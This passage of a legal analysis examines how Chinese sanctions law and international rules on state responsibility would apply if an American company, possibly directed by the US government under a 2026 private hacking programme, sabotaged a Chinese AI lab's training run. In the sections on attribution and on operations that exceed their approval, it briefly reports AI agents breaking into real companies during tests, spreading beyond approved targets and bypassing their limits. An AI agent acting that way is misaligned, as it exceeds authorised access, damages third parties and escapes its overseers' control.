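Such sanctions usually have very little effect on American arms makers. WilmerHale, in *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire*, expected a later round over Taiwan to be "largely symbolic". Skydio was more vulnerable because it bought all its batteries from one supplier in China, as Engadget's *China sanctions US drone maker Skydio in ongoing trade war* reports. Chang and Wu, in *US drone maker Skydio faces battery crisis amid China sanctions*, identify the supplier as a Dongguan subsidiary of the Japanese company TDK.

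On 30 October, Bry told customers that Skydio would ration batteries to one per drone. The company had a substantial stock and was already developing other suppliers, but it expected none to deliver before spring 2025. It gave customers who received too few batteries longer software licences and warranties. Chang and Wu report that Skydio also sought help from Taiwan's leadership and from Kurt Campbell, then US deputy secretary of state. The company survived and now advertises more than 10,000 drone flights for public safety during the 2026 football World Cup.

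On 4 April 2025, China added Skydio and ten other American companies to the Unreliable Entity List, which barred them from trade with China and from new investment there (China's Ministry of Commerce's *The working mechanism on the list of unreliable entities announced the inclusion* (2025)). This changed little for Skydio, because nobody in China could lawfully deal with it anyway. China has suspended all 11 listings under the trade truce, but the suspension covers only the Unreliable Entity List. A Chinese battery maker wanting to supply Skydio would still have to check whether the 2024 order forbade it.

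### Who the law reaches

The law has only 16 articles. National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国反外国制裁法* (2021) contains the official text together with the drafting reports.

Article 3 describes the situation that legislators mainly had in mind. A foreign state breaches international law, imposes discriminatory restrictions on Chinese citizens or organisations, and so interferes in China's internal affairs. Under Article 4, a ministry may then put anyone who directly or indirectly helped to draft, decide on or carry out those restrictions on a *countermeasure list*. Article 5 extends the penalties to people and organisations that may have had no part in the matter:

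- the spouse and immediate relatives of a listed person
- the senior managers and actual controllers of a listed organisation
- organisations in which a listed person is a senior manager
- organisations that a listed person or organisation controls, or helped to set up or run

These extensions could matter a great deal to an AI company whose leaders have other businesses. Elon Musk, for example, runs both xAI and Tesla, which has a large factory in Shanghai. If China listed Musk over something xAI had done, it could act against Tesla too.

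Relatives are also at risk. When China sanctioned the Japanese lawmaker Seki Hei in September 2025, it also refused visas to his immediate family, CGTN (2025) reported. The law makes no exception for relatives who live in China. As worded, the law would allow a ministry to freeze a couple's flat in Wuhan if China had listed their daughter for working on the sabotage in California.

Article 6 allows a ministry to refuse visas or deport people, to seize or freeze property, to ban dealings with the target, and to take "other necessary measures". An earlier draft also allowed confiscation, but legislators removed that power after some members of the Standing Committee urged caution. A ministry can therefore freeze a company's bank account but has no express power to keep the money.

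The ministry's decision is final under Article 7, so the target cannot appeal to a court. The drafters attributed this to the sovereign nature of the measures. A ministry may lift its measures if circumstances change, but until then every organisation and person in China must obey them.

### Article 15 and the private saboteur

Article 3 fits the sabotage scenario badly. Corrupting a training run is not much like imposing sanctions, and if the company acts alone, no foreign state has done anything.

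Article 15 fits much better. It applies the law's provisions to foreign states, organisations or individuals that carry out, assist or support acts endangering China's sovereignty, security or development interests. A company can meet that description even if its government has not restricted anyone.

The drafting history supports this reading. The provision began as a paragraph of Article 3, aimed at people and organisations that promoted or funded separatism. Some legislators and government departments objected that the rest of the law responded to foreign sanctions, while this paragraph dealt with unlawful acts of a different kind, including those by private parties. The drafters therefore gave it its own article. They also dropped the word "seriously", so the harm no longer has to be serious.

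Some Chinese lawyers were more cautious. *From Legislation to Action* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that the structure and phrasing of the 2021 law made harm to development interests a secondary concern, but that the implementing regulations of March 2025 changed this. Article 3 mentions private acts that harm China's interests alongside foreign interference, and allows a ministry to list people for either. It would now be hard to argue that a deliberate attack on a leading Chinese AI lab falls outside the law.

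In practice, though, China has mostly used the law against private bodies it accuses of helping a foreign government. In October 2025 it sanctioned five American subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder, for assisting a US trade investigation. Like the order against Skydio, the Hanwha order cites both Article 3 and Article 15 (China's Ministry of Commerce's *Decision on Taking Countermeasures Against Five US-Related Subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean* (2025)).

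The pattern continued in August 2026, when China banned dealings with six American organisations after the United States added 43 Chinese companies to a list of firms it links to forced labour. China said the six had supported the restrictions (Wu and Leung (2026), in *‘No choice but to take necessary countermeasures’*). One was Altana Technologies, which uses AI to map supply chains. The state-run newspaper Global Times, in *No need to show courtesy to the enforcers and accomplices* (2026), accused Altana of guiding US customs officers to Chinese goods.

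China has also punished people and organizations for their own actions. In December 2024 it froze the assets of two Canadian advocacy groups, the Uyghur Rights Advocacy Project and the Canada-Tibet Committee, according to Xinhua (2024). A year later it sanctioned Shigeru Iwasaki, a former head of Japan's joint military staff, who had become a consultant to Taiwan's government (China Daily). These cases concern Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tibet, where China says its sovereignty is at stake. To punish a company for damage to a commercial lab, China would have to rely on its security or development interests instead. That would be a new use of the law, but Article 7 would make it very difficult to challenge.

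### What the 2025 regulations added

Premier Li Qiang signed the law's implementing regulations on 24 March 2025. *实施《中华人民共和国反外国制裁法》的规定* lists many kinds of property that China can freeze, including company shares, intellectual property and money that customers still owe. An AI lab with no office in China may still own Chinese patents and trademarks. The law's "other necessary measures" now expressly include fines, bans on trade and investment, and limits on providing data or personal information to the target.

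A ban on dealings can also cover education, scientific work and legal services. If the sabotaged lab sued the American company in China, the company might have trouble hiring a Chinese lawyer. The regulations let people in China ask for permission to deal with a listed company in special circumstances, and a law firm could apply.

The regulations also set out a procedure, but it gives the target little protection. An order must state whom it covers, what the measures are and when they start. The ministry may investigate and consult foreign parties first, but it doesn't have to. A listed company can apply for relief by showing that it has corrected its conduct and dealt with the consequences. For a training run that failed months ago, that would presumably mean paying compensation.

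Anyone in China who ignores an order risks losing government contracts, foreign trade and the right to send data abroad. The authorities can also stop the people responsible from leaving the country.

Another provision allows China to sanction those who bring or take part in foreign lawsuits that harm its sovereignty, security or development interests. Yin and colleagues give the example of American states that sued Chinese government bodies over the COVID-19 pandemic. An American lab that sued a Chinese competitor for distilling its models might also be at risk if China decided the lawsuit was part of an effort to hold back its AI industry.

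### The right to sue

Article 12 forbids anyone to carry out or help carry out a foreign state's discriminatory restrictions on Chinese citizens or organisations. A Chinese party harmed by a violation can sue for compensation and ask a court to stop the conduct.

The first known case under Article 12 arose from a maritime construction contract. According to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026*, a Chinese company finished the work in June 2024, but the customer, "Company S", withheld a final payment of $11.86 million because a third country had sanctioned the Chinese company. In September the Nanjing Maritime Court allowed the Chinese company to have the ship arrested. The Chinese company sued on 11 October for 86 million yuan, roughly the amount of the missing payment. The parties later settled, so the court never had to decide how far the article extends. The arrest probably mattered more than the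 legal argument, because Company S could not use the ship until the dispute was resolved.

The lab in the scenario could not rely on Article 12 if the American company had acted alone, because there would be no foreign restriction to carry out. The lab would have to bring an ordinary claim for damage instead. A Chinese customer might have a better case under Article 12 against an AI company that closed its account to comply with American sanctions, but the article would not obviously apply if the company acted purely under its own terms of service.

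### The decrees of April 2026

China's State Council added two more sets of rules in April 2026. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) found that they contain few new legal concepts and organise and selectively expand powers China had developed since 2020.

Decree 835 targets foreign laws that China considers improperly extraterritorial. China can put foreign organisations and individuals on a *malicious entity list* if they promote such measures or help carry them out, as Zheng, Ying and colleagues, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain. China has already invoked the decree twice in response to EU investigations, according to CMS's *State Council Decree 835 countering unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction measures in practice*. But like Article 12, the decree depends on a foreign state's measure, so it gives China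 no further recourse against a company that commits sabotage on its own initiative.

Decree 834 protects industrial supply chains. Regfollower notes that, unlike China's earlier rules, it targets commercial activity directly and doesn't just respond to foreign legislation. That could make it relevant to a company that stops supplying chips or cloud computing to a Chinese lab. China would have little reason to use it for a break-in, since Article 15 already provides for harsher penalties.

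### When a measure is a countermeasure

Chinese officials call nearly all of these penalties countermeasures. The law's Chinese term is *fanzhi cuoshi*, while the Chinese version of the Articles on State Responsibility uses *fan cuoshi*. English translators generally write "countermeasure" for both, although a measure under the Chinese law need not meet the conditions international law sets for countermeasures.

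A countermeasure under the Articles suspends an obligation owed to the state that committed the wrongful act. China cannot owe obligations under international law to a private American company, so in the directed version it would have to suspend one it owes to the United States. It could choose an obligation that benefits the company, such as a trade commitment.

The aim must be compliance, not punishment, so China would need to demand something, such as compensation for the lab. It would also have to choose, as far as possible, measures it could later reverse. Freezing an account meets this condition better than confiscating it.

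Proportionality depends on more than financial losses. In 1978, France stopped the American airline Pan Am from flying passengers to Paris with a change of aircraft in London, and the United States ordered a halt to some Air France flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators considered the principle at stake between the two governments as well as the airlines' losses, and did not find the American response clearly disproportionate. In 1997, however, the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia had acted disproportionately by diverting most of the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project.

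China could therefore argue that a state attack on its AI industry justifies a response worth more than the lab's $300 million. A halt to all exports of a critical mineral to the United States might still be excessive.

Countermeasures can never include force, violations of fundamental human rights, or interference with the inviolability of diplomats. China therefore could not justify arbitrarily detaining an uninvolved employee by citing the company's actions.

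A state must normally make a demand, give notice and offer talks before it takes a countermeasure, but China's domestic procedure does not guarantee these steps. The 2025 regulations make consultation optional, and Yin and colleagues write that the foreign ministry has generally just added names to the list.

The drafters of Article 3 described foreign unilateral sanctions as internationally wrongful acts and concluded that China's response was legitimate. Many American lawyers would dispute that, since the United States regards its sanctions as lawful, but the argument at least alleges a wrongful act by a state as grounds for the response. Article 15 does not require such an act, so a measure that rests on it alone needs some other justification in international law.

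### If the company acted alone

If the company acts alone, China is limited to retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful measures. China still has many options, because most of what the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law allows, including visa refusals and bans on dealings, normally breaches no international obligation.

Freezing property is harder to classify. China and the United States have no investment treaty, but customary international law protects foreigners from expropriation without compensation. A short freeze is unlikely to violate that rule, but one that lasts for years with no way to end it starts to resemble expropriation. The United States would have trouble objecting to freezes in principle, because it regularly freezes foreigners' assets itself, including those of people it accuses of hacking.

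China could also leave the matter to its courts. If the lab sued for its losses and asked a judge to freeze the company's assets until the trial, the freeze would be ordinary legal process and would not need to be justified as a countermeasure, provided that the court treated the company fairly.

The law is less certain if American officials tolerated the company's disruption. If due diligence is a binding duty and they breached it, China could take countermeasures, but only in proportion to the injury the breach caused. Otherwise China is again limited to retorsion.

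### Trade rules and the security exception

A ban on dealings is no longer retorsion if it breaks a trade agreement. China and the United States both belong to the WTO, whose main agreement on goods generally forbids members to ban imports from or exports to each other. An order that stops a Chinese factory from shipping batteries to an American drone maker, or electrical equipment to an American AI lab, could violate that rule even though it affects only one buyer.

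China would probably invoke the security exception in Article XXI of the same agreement. It lets a member take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel examined Russian restrictions on goods in transit from Ukraine. It held that a panel can decide for itself whether an emergency exists, and that ordinary political or economic differences are not enough to create one.

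Under that test, China's defence would be fairly strong in the directed version, where one government has secretly attacked another country's industry. It would be weaker in the lone version, because a private company's crime is not obviously an emergency between states. China could point to the wider tension over AI, but it would also have to explain why it still traded normally with most American companies.

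The United States is badly placed to make this argument, because it maintains that each WTO member alone judges its own security interests. In 2022 a WTO panel rejected the American security defence in a case China brought over steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States kept the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has had no members since 2020. If China lost a case over sanctions on an American AI lab, it could block the ruling in the same way.

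## Nicaragua v. United States: when a state answers for private actors

China could take countermeasures over the sabotage only if the company's act counted as an act of the United States, or if the US government had broken a duty of its own. The leading case is Nicaragua v. United States. In the early 1980s the United States backed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and Nicaragua sued. In June 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had broken international law in several ways, but that its support did not make everything the contras did an act of the United States.

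### The contras and the CIA

According to press reports cited by the Court, the contras grew from about 500 men in December 1981 to 12,000 two years later. They relied heavily on American help. The CIA armed and trained them, paid their leaders and gave them intelligence on Nicaraguan troop movements. The Court found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the FDN, one of the two main contra groups.

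Nicaragua argued that the contras were mercenaries with no real independence, so the United States was responsible for every murder, rape and kidnapping they committed. The Court first considered whether the contras depended on the United States so completely that they were in effect part of its government. The evidence did not show this, because some armed opposition had existed before the Americans arrived and the contras kept fighting after US military aid ended in autumn 1984. Nicaragua's lawyers pointed out that every offensive followed new American funding. The Court replied that the money made an offensive possible but did not prove that the United States had planned it.

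The Court then set out the test now known as effective control. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control of the military or paramilitary operations" during which the contras allegedly committed the crimes (International Court of Justice, 1986, para. 115). Even a decisive American role in funding the contras, choosing their targets and planning their operations was not enough by itself, because the contras could have committed the crimes without American direction.

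This passage addresses the part of Nicaragua's claim that concerned atrocities, which an armed group can easily commit on its own initiative during an operation that somebody else planned. It does not necessarily mean that a government could plan an entire attack and escape responsibility for it. In the AI scenario, the sabotage is the planned operation itself, so officials who chose the lab, planned the attack and could call it off would be much closer to having effective control of it than the United States was with the contras' murders.

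### What the United States did itself

The United States did have to answer for attacks that the CIA ran more closely. In early 1984, after the president had authorised the operation, people paid and instructed by a US agency laid mines in Nicaraguan ports. Others attacked oil installations and a naval base, using speedboats and weapons supplied by the US government. The CIA called these men "unilaterally controlled Latino assets". Nicaragua did not prove that American soldiers took part directly, but American agents had helped to plan, direct and support the attacks, so the Court treated the attacks as acts of the United States.

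The United States also broke the law by supporting the contras, whatever they did with it. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the judgment, *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, twelve of the fifteen judges held that training, arming and financing the contras breached the rule against intervention. Some of this support also counted as unlawful force. Fourteen judges found that the United States had encouraged violations of humanitarian law by giving the contras a manual on psychological warfare, which discussed shooting civilians who tried to leave a town. They did not hold the United States responsible for any such shootings.

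A government that gave an AI company money and tools for sabotage could break the law by helping, even if the attack remained a private act. China would still have to identify the rule that the help broke. Nicaragua could show intervention because the United States was backing an armed rebellion. Helping to spoil one commercial lab's training run would be a much weaker case for intervention.

### The rules of attribution

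The Articles on State Responsibility draw on this judgment. Article 4 covers *state organs*, such as an army or the NSA. An organ acts for the state even when it exceeds its orders. Chen and colleagues give the example of a military cyber officer who uses official systems to disable another country's power grid without permission. If the officer broke into a system purely for private profit, that would not be an act of the state.

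A private group can also count as a state organ if it depends completely on the state and has no autonomy. That claim failed in Nicaragua v. United States. An AI company with its own investors, customers and management would almost never qualify.

Article 5 covers private bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, as long as they are acting in that capacity. A security firm hired by a government for national cyber defence could qualify, as could an internet provider required to carry out surveillance. International law has no exact definition of governmental authority, but Chen and colleagues suggest distinguishing what a state does as a sovereign from what it does as a commercial actor. Like a state organ, a body covered by Article 5 still acts for the state when it exceeds its authority.

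Article 8 covers private people who in fact act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Lawyers often run the three together. Mačák, in *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission’s Articles on State Responsibility* (2016), argues that they are separate and that any one is enough. A draft from the 1990s required "direction and control", and the Commission deliberately changed the "and" to "or". On this reading, they work as follows:

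- *Instructions* are a request or order to carry out a particular operation, even if the state leaves the details open.
- *Direction* is a continuing relationship in which the state guides a subordinate group without ordering each act. Threats and inducements are typical evidence of it.
- *Control* means that the state can determine how the operation begins, proceeds and ends.

A company that goes beyond its instructions generally acts for itself, unless the extra conduct was incidental to the job. If officials told the American company to spoil one training run and it also wiped the lab's archives, the United States would answer for the first act but probably not the second. AI agents could easily exceed their instructions in this way, and some have already broken into real companies while trying to complete a test. If the NSA had run the agents itself, the United States would answer for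 both acts.

Article 11 deals with private conduct that a state later adopts. The classic example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran by militants in November 1979. Shortly before, Ayatollah Khomeini had urged young Iranians to step up their attacks on the United States. The International Court held in 1980 that this general call was not an instruction to seize the embassy. But about two weeks into the occupation, Khomeini, who now led the country, decreed that it would continue until the United States handed over the deposed shah. The Court treated the occupation from that point on as an act of Iran.

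According to Chen and colleagues, adoption has to be clear and explicit and come from the highest level of government. Approving of the conduct or benefiting from it isn't enough. They also mention the Tallinn Manual's suggestion that a state might adopt a private cyber operation by shielding it from attempts to stop it. If the American company's attack were still under way and US agencies blocked the lab's efforts to end it, China could argue that the United States had adopted the attack.

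### Effective control or overall control

Thirteen years after the Nicaragua judgment, the Yugoslavia tribunal proposed a looser test. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, faced some charges that applied only if the war in Bosnia was an international conflict, which depended on whether Yugoslavia controlled the Bosnian Serb forces. In July 1999 the appeal judges held that Yugoslavia had *overall control* of them. The International Law Commission quotes the ruling as describing control that goes "beyond the mere financing and equipping of such forces" and includes a part in planning and supervising their operations. The state doesn't have to control each operation. The judges applied this test only to organised armed groups and kept the stricter one for individuals and loosely organised groups.

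The International Court responded in 2007, in its ruling on Bosnia's claim that Serbia was responsible for genocide, including the massacre at Srebrenica. It kept effective control as the test. The Yugoslavia tribunal tried individuals, so it had not needed to rule on the responsibility of states. The Court said overall control might be suitable for deciding whether a war was international, but would make states answer for too much conduct that was not their own. It therefore found that Serbia was not responsible for committing the genocide, but was responsible for failing to prevent it.

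Some lawyers want the overall control test to apply to cyber operations. Governments often work through hackers without closely directing them, and they can deliberately stop short of effective control to benefit from an attack without being responsible for it. In Mačák's example, a state that supplied hackers with malware and coordinated their choice of targets would probably have overall control but not effective control.

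Others object that a looser test would make unfounded accusations easier and could escalate conflicts. It also fits most hackers poorly, because they rarely have the structure and chain of command of an armed group. An AI company is structured but not armed, so a court would have to extend the test to ordinary businesses before China could use it in the scenario.

Mačák and, in a 2025 report, Chen and colleagues agree that effective control is the current law and that states have not yet created a looser rule for cyber operations. The Netherlands, Brazil, Norway and Ireland have taken the same position on control in their statements on cyber law. The report is not fully independent of Mačák's article, because it cites the article often and Mačák was one of its reviewers.

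Mačák thinks the Yugoslavia tribunal confused the rules that classify wars with the rules that make states responsible, but sees room for the law to develop a new test between the two existing ones. Chen and colleagues think overall control itself might instead become a special rule for cyber operations. They doubt this would solve the problem, though, because many hackers share a government's aims without taking its orders.

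### The AI company and its government

In the directed version of the scenario, the written order is an instruction under Article 8. Article 5 might also apply if the government had formally given the company public powers, which is easier to imagine after the American programme of August 2026. In the lone version, none of the rules applies unless the government later adopts the sabotage.

The tolerated version resembles a lesser-known part of the Nicaragua case. In 1984 the State Department indicated that the administration had decided "not to discourage" private Americans from supporting the contras. The Court did not treat this private aid as an act of the United States, though it recorded that the government knew about it. By the same reasoning, the tolerated sabotage would remain a private act.

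Real companies can have closer ties to their government than the scenario assumes. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, and it could do the same with an AI company. Owning shares, even all of them, does not by itself make a company's conduct the state's. The Berne Union's *State responsibility for acts of SOEs* treats state-owned enterprises as generally separate from the state, with Article 5 as a narrow exception. The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) recognises another exception, for a state that uses its ownership to achieve a particular result. The United States could therefore be responsible if the government used its votes to push the sabotage through.

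Defence contracts are also common. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Such a contract helps attribute a company's actions to the state only if those actions are part of the contracted work. Mačák gives the example of a company that a state hires to check its networks for weaknesses. If the company's employees use their access to attack another state, the attack is not attributed to the state that hired them, because it goes far beyond the job. Likewise, a contract to supply the Pentagon with a chatbot would not by itself make the United States responsible if the company wrecked a Chinese training run. A contract to disrupt foreign computer systems might, because it could contain the state's instruction to do so.

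Security clearances prove even less. A clearance lets an employee see secrets, but it gives them no public powers and is not an order to act. Chinese investigators might still be interested in clearances, because they show that officials could have given the company secret instructions. But millions of Americans hold clearances, so a clearance on its own is very weak evidence.

Private encouragement is harder to judge. Suppose an official tells the company's chief executive over dinner that Washington would be delighted if the Chinese lab fell behind. Mačák, like Chen and colleagues, considers encouragement insufficient because the company remains free to ignore it. If the official adds that a large contract depends on the lab's failure, or threatens the company with an investigation, the conversation starts to look like direction. Even then, one remark would probably not be enough, because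 direction implies a continuing relationship in which the company is subordinate. China would have a better case if officials kept up the pressure for months and the company depended heavily on government work.

A state's encouragement may also itself be unlawful. Mačák notes that international law has no general ban on inciting others to commit wrongful acts. But in the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice included "encouraging" military and paramilitary activities in its finding of unlawful intervention. China could try to extend that finding to cyber sabotage, but the sabotage would have to be serious enough to be coercive.

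A government that praises an act after the event does not usually adopt it, because it can welcome the act without accepting responsibility for it. A president who said that the Chinese lab had got what it deserved would only be expressing approval. To adopt the disruption, the president would need to use plainer words than Khomeini did in the Tehran case, because Khomeini also decided to prolong an occupation that was still going on. A spoiled training run is already over, so there may be nothing to prolong.

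A government's careless praise could become evidence that it was involved from the start. After an attack on an oil depot at Corinto, Nicaragua, a reporter asked President Reagan whether the CIA should be involved in planning such raids. Reagan defended covert action in general and refused to comment on specific operations. The Court took this as an admission that the United States had something to do with the attack, but not that Americans had taken part directly.

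### Proving who gave the order

Even in the directed version, China may never see the written order. In court, the state that makes the accusation normally has to prove it. Some scholars would shift that burden to the accused state for cyber operations, because it has better access to the evidence. Chen and colleagues find no basis for that in current law, but they disagree among themselves about disputes outside court. The Chinese authors believe the injured state should generally produce the evidence there too, while the European authors think a burden of proof in the strict sense exists only before a court or another third party.

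International law has no single standard of proof either. Some courts have accepted evidence as sufficient unless the other side rebuts it, while others have required more, up to proof beyond reasonable doubt. In the Bosnian case, the International Court required fully conclusive evidence because genocide is so grave a charge. For cyber operations, the prevailing view is that a state needs stronger evidence the more severely it intends to respond. China would therefore need stronger evidence to suspend a treaty obligation than to make a diplomatic protest.

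The European authors say that international law sets no particular standard for a state that responds without going to court. The Chinese authors want a minimum threshold but are unsure whether anyone can define it. Governments' own formulas, such as Germany's "sufficient level of confidence", don't settle what the standard is.

Nicaragua had unusually good evidence, including American budget laws, a congressional committee's report, the testimony of a former CIA analyst and a sworn statement from a former contra leader. The Court treated press reports only as support for other evidence. It attributed a manual on psychological warfare to the United States because the congressional report confirmed that the CIA had written it. It refused to attribute a second manual, on sabotage, because only newspaper reports linked that one to the CIA. Even with this evidence, Nicaragua could not prove that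 the United States had effective control over the contras. China would probably need an American witness, a leak or a congressional inquiry to prove its own case.

Chinese intelligence might instead steal the order from an American computer. In 1949, the International Court considered a similar case, in which Britain had collected evidence by sweeping mines in Albanian waters without permission. The court condemned the operation but still relied on what Britain had found. The European authors would likewise let a state act on illegally obtained evidence, provided that its accusation is correct and it answers separately for the way it got the evidence. The Chinese authors argue that good faith generally rules out such evidence and that a response based on it should not be considered lawful. Because China's government holds that unauthorised entry into another state's networks can violate sovereignty,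 their view could prevent it from using the stolen order as grounds for countermeasures.

China is unlikely to have to convince a court anyway. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction during the Nicaragua dispute, and China has not accepted it either, so a case could proceed only under a specific treaty or by agreement. Even if China won, it might not be compensated. The Court ordered the United States to pay reparations to Nicaragua, but the United States never paid, and Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991.

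### Public accusations

Governments used to be reluctant to blame each other for cyberattacks. Mačák describes how American investigators traced a huge theft of government data in the late 1990s to the Russian government, yet the United States never officially accused Russia. Estonia was an early exception. During the 2007 cyberattacks, its foreign minister wrote that Russia was attacking the country, but another member of the government soon admitted that Estonia did not have enough evidence of official Russian involvement.

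Public accusations are now much more common, and they often come with little evidence, partly because publishing evidence can reveal how an intelligence agency got it. Governments also face little legal pressure to publish. Among the states that have set out their views on cyber law, Chen and colleagues found none that considers disclosure a legal duty. A false accusation may damage the accusing government's reputation, but it might not break international law unless that government also takes countermeasures or uses force.

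Even without proof, an accusation can warn the attacker, win support from allies and prepare the public for retorsion. Officials can also choose words that sound serious but allege very little in law. For example, the American agencies claimed that Beijing was probably aware of the distillation by Chinese firms, but awareness alone would not make the copying an act of the Chinese state.

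## The 2026 US programme for private cyber operations

A state that blames a foreign government for a company's hacking usually has to show that the government ordered it. On 12 August 2026, President Trump publicly committed the US government to giving such orders. His memorandum, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), directs the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security to build a programme in which private American companies break into and disrupt the computers of foreign criminal groups. The programme is not aimed at AI labs, but it is the closest existing public policy to a government directing a company to disrupt a foreign AI program.

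### From the March strategy to the August memorandum

The Trump administration's four-page national cyber strategy, released on 6 March 2026, promised to "unleash the private sector by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks" (quoted in Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage in Certain*). Many people wondered whether this meant *hack-back*, in which the victim of a cyberattack attacks the intruder on its own authority, or even *letters of marque*, the licences governments once gave private ships to attack enemy vessels.

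Officials denied both later that month. Thomas Lind, an adviser to the national cyber director, told a conference in Prague that "we're not interested in fighting pirates with pirates", according to The Record's *White House pours cold water on cyber ‘letters of marque’ speculation*. The director, Sean Cairncross, said he was not talking about companies running offensive campaigns. He wanted them to tell the government what they could see on their networks.

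The August memorandum keeps the ban on independent hack-back, but companies will now carry out offensive operations under federal direction, which is hard to reconcile with what Cairncross said in March. By September he was defending the programme, saying that letting businesses help the government deter cybercrime would benefit all Americans (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*).

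Congress could have authorised something similar, since the US Constitution gives it the power to grant letters of marque. In August 2025, Congressman David Schweikert introduced a bill to use that power against foreign scam operations. Ivezic (2026) notes in *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back* that the bill stalled in committee and the administration bypassed it.

### Who may take part, and in what

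The programme is open to "private United States companies", large or small, although the memorandum does not define what makes a company American. Applicants need secure premises, vetted staff and a record of successful cyber operations. They must sign a contract with one of the two departments, which can require a bond that the company forfeits if it breaks the contract. The bond would be at least $1 million, a trivial sum for a leading AI developer.

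Cooper and Chertoff expect most participants to be defence contractors and small firms that specialise in offensive hacking. Baker McKenzie's *United States President Authorizes Private Sector Cyber Operations Program* (2026) also lists technology and cloud companies as likely candidates. The text does not exclude AI labs.

Participants may conduct two kinds of operation. In a *cyber surveillance operation*, they enter a system without the owner's permission to collect information undetected. In a *cyber effects operation*, they manipulate, disrupt, degrade or destroy a system or the information on it. Corrupting a training run would be an effects operation.

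Two directors, one from each department, must review every proposed operation and give the company written approval and direction before it acts. They may not approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Cooper and Chertoff note that the memorandum doesn't specify whether someone more senior could approve such an operation. The sabotage in the scenario would probably fall within these limits, since it hurts nobody and breaks no machines.

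Ivezic, who once ran a company that tested the defences of NATO governments, doubts that the review will stay careful. Companies can produce proposals quickly with software, while two officials with other duties must read them all. The memorandum also requires the programme to automate its work where appropriate.

The two directors had until 11 October to write operating procedures, and they cannot approve any operation until those exist. Four days after the deadline, the government was still moving to appoint people to run the programme, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (2026). As of early December, neither the procedures nor the name of any participating company was publicly known. The government may have finished the procedures in secret, because the memorandum does not require it to publish them and a classified annex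 governs how officials choose targets.

### Federal control at home and abroad

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, exempts only the lawfully authorised work of law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The memorandum therefore treats every operation as part of federal law enforcement and has companies act only "on behalf of and under the supervision of the Federal Government". The more closely officials control a company, the better it can argue that the intrusion was the agency's work.

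Cooper and Chertoff note that no court has squarely decided whether the exemption protects a private company working for an agency. Courts have also had little reason to define "lawfully authorised". When American police have disrupted networks of hijacked computers, they have usually had a court order, help from foreign partners, or both. Ivezic asks what existing power would let a law enforcement agency destroy a system abroad.

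The same wording supports holding the United States responsible under international law. A state is responsible for private conduct that it instructs, directs or controls, and the programme requires written direction and federal control of every operation. Ivezic concludes that Washington cannot reassure Americans that it controls the companies and also deny responsibility for what they do. He is surely right about approved operations, because officials would have accepted the target and the plan in advance and could call the operation off. That should satisfy even the strict test of effective control.

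The injured state would still have to show that the operation broke an international obligation. The memorandum includes a promise to respect America's obligations but no explanation of how the operations will do so. The United States could cite its view that entering a computer abroad is not unlawful in itself, but that defence is weaker when the operation destroys something. It would also struggle to justify the damage as a countermeasure, because countermeasures respond to wrongs by states and the programme targets criminals. If a gang worked from Cambodia, for example, American lawyers would first need to identify a wrong by Cambodia itself. They could accuse it of failing to stop the gang, but the United States has questioned whether states have a general duty to do that.

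The memorandum would not prove who ordered a particular attack. If investigators in Beijing traced a corrupted training run to an American company, the US government could reply that the company was not in the programme, or that nobody had approved the operation. China might not believe this, and the victim might assume that US officials had signed an approval even if the company had acted alone.

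Legally attributing an operation to a state can even hurt the victim, because many cyber insurance policies exclude state-backed attacks. Under model clauses from the London market, the main evidence of state backing is the conclusion of the government of the country where the affected computers are located. If an approved operation damaged a Dutch company's server and the Dutch government blamed the United States, the company's insurer would have a strong reason to contest the claim. Ivezic stresses that this would depend on the policy's wording.

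### Operations that exceed their approval

If officials approve an operation against one server and the company's AI agents spread to others and wipe them too, the company must stop, follow procedures to limit the intrusion's effects, and immediately notify the centre that runs the programme, which notifies the Justice Department. The memorandum's examples of such mistakes all involve harm to Americans or to computers in the United States. It does not require anyone to warn or compensate a foreign owner, or to tell the owner's government.

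A company that exceeds its authorisation could lose its legal protection at home, since the hacking exemption covers only authorised activity. It might also forfeit its bond and face lawsuits. Cooper and Chertoff cite a recent Supreme Court decision involving the military contractor Fluor, under which contractors cannot claim the government's immunity for conduct that the government did not order or authorise. They warn that AI agents that bypass their limits would by definition be outside government supervision. In *License to Hack*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects agents to make it more likely that companies exceed their authorisation. The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 make that a realistic concern.

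It is less clear whether the United States would be responsible for the extra damage. If the company had only received instructions, the government could argue that wiping the other servers exceeded them. But according to the International Law Commission's commentary, when a state has effective control of an operation, the conduct is attributed to the state even if the people involved ignored particular instructions. The memorandum calls for the government's "complete oversight and control" of how companies perform, which the injured state would cite as evidence of effective control.

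The US government's best reply would be that attribution depends on the control it had in practice, even if the paperwork provided for more. Officials who approve a plan and then wait for a report have little control over software that makes thousands of decisions in an hour. If a tribunal rejected that argument, the company could be liable in the United States for acting without authority while the United States was responsible abroad for the same act.

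### Could a Chinese AI lab be a target?

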